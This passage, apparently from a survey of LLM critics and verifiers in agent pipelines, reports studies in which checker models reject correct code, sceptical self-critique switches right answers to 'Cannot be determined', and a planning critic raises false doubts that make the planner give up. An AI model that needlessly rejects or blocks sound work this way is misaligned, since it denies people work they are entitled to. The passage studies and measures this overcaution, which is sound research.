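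Asking a checker for more than a verdict can also make it stricter. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models whether short programs met their requirements. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. When they also had to explain the verdict and fix the code, the rates were 16.0% and 0.8%. Some of the programs labeled correct had real defects, and with corrected labels the share wrongly rejected rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%. The fixes were still useful, since 93.1% of those for faulty programs passed the tests.

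*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) uses the term "over-correction" for a model's tendency to assume there is something to fix when it must produce a fix. It suggests having the model list the requirements, check the code against each one and give a verdict, without requiring a fix. A pipeline could still ask for a fix after a rejection. Strict instructions can cause similar harm. NOD's Director completed fewer tasks when it required more evidence.

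### The same critique on two kinds of question

*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) tested models that drafted an answer, then criticised and revised it in the same response. In one version, the prompt told the model to be sceptical and look for cognitive biases and overconfidence. With Gemma 3 27B, this critique raised accuracy by 6.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered it by 6.1 points on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes or on the facts they are given.

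In one BBQ question, one neighbour is unemployed and has low vision, and the other wears glasses and is an engineer at a technology company. The model had to choose which of them works as a developer. It first chose the engineer, the expected answer. It then generated the objection that an engineer is not necessarily a developer and changed its answer to "Cannot be determined".

The counts show how the break-even condition applies.

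| Gemma 3 27B | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Draft answers that were wrong | 32.9% | 10.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 75 (28%) | 59 (54%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 25 (4.6%) | 126 (12.7%) |
| Break-even share of wrong drafts | 14% | 19% |

The critique corrected a larger share of the wrong answers on BBQ than on TruthfulQA, but BBQ had few wrong answers to correct. It also changed right answers to wrong ones almost three times as often on BBQ, and 122 of those 126 answers became "Cannot be determined". If the critique had made only 4.6% of the right answers wrong, results on BBQ would have improved slightly.

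Li-Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the critique to suit the task. A critique based on legal reasoning raised Gemma's score by 3.9 points on TruthfulQA and lowered it by only 0.4 on BBQ, so the choice matters. But they did not test a system that chooses the critique automatically. Gemma was also an extreme case. The sceptical critique helped all six models on TruthfulQA, but on BBQ it lowered accuracy for three and slightly raised it for the other three.

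### Limiting a critic to code

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) tests the effect of having the same critic review more of a pipeline. The VERITAS pipeline tests medical hypotheses, such as whether one group of heart patients pumps less blood per beat than healthy people. Its agents plan an analysis, measure structures in medical images, write and run statistical code, and interpret the results. By default, the critic is active only during image measurement and coding. The table shows results for the version built on small open models, with ten runs per hypothesis. Evidence accuracy measures whether the computed statistics support the right conclusion, and verdict accuracy measures whether the agents' final answer is right.

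| Critic's scope | Evidence accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60.8% | 73.2% |
| Images and code only | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| Planning and interpretation as well | 53.2% | 66.5% |

Extending the critic lowered evidence accuracy by 10.2 points. Stoffl and colleagues read the runs and found three causes. During planning, the critic raised false doubts about whether the data could answer the question, and the planner then gave up or measured something else. The critic also recommended more complicated statistical tests. The extra discussion lengthened the text passed to the agent that wrote the code, and the code got worse. The harm attributed to complicated tests may partly reflect the scoring, because such a test can be reasonable without matching the expected one.

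The result is a good reason not to extend the critic to planning, where it has no error message or test result to work from. It is weaker evidence for using a critic at all, because the default critic raised one measure by 2.6 points but lowered the other by 1.8.

### Retrying, switching models and calling a person

The right response to a critic's alarm depends on why the agent is failing, which the alarm alone doesn't reveal. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three reasons why a coding agent may fail. If the task is too hard for most models, the software should stop or call a person. If the model is too weak, the software should switch to a stronger one. A retry makes sense only if the model can usually do the task and this attempt went wrong.

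The alarms they tested did not distinguish these cases. They used runs by seven models on 500 software problems to train predictors that estimated from an unfinished run whether it would fail. The predictors' AUROC was about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same problem reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's identity, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions. The predictors were fairly simple, so a better one might get more information from the run. A critic can still have a high AUROC because it has learned to recognise hard tasks, where a retry is least likely to work. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* could have the same weakness, since its accuracy was tested on only 21 tasks.

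Shi and Assunção cite an earlier system in which restarting flagged runs raised success by only 0.2 points. Restarts can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that used 15–20% fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Xiao and colleagues tried to intervene only when it was likely to help. They used their copied runs to train a small model to predict success with and without a second look at the surroundings. The resulting policy allowed at most one second look per run. In 300 test runs, it turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never intervened in the 75 runs where the agent had received correct information. A simpler policy, which looked only for signs of faulty information and intervened about as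 often, gained 2.0 points, and the difference between the policies could be due to chance. The researchers did not test a version that allowed several second looks, so the value of the limit is unknown. The best argument for it is that one mistaken intervention set off others on HotPotQA.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) proposes leaving an agent alone if it is likely to recover from an error by itself. With Kimi as the agent's model, 71% of the errors that the system predicted would persist did, and the system identified 59% of all persistent errors. Intervening based on its predictions would still interrupt some agents that were about to recover.

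The evidence for switching models is stronger, but the benefit depends on recognising failures. Shi and Assunção calculated that sending every failed software problem to one fixed second model would raise the success rate by 6.9 points, if the software could identify every failure. Choosing the most promising model for each problem in advance added only 0.4 points, so most of the benefit came from having a second attempt. All seven models failed on 64 problems, which accounted for 45% of all failures. Those problems would need a person or a more capable model. At the refund desk, a late refund without a manager's approval has to go to a person, because no retry or stronger model can supply the approval.
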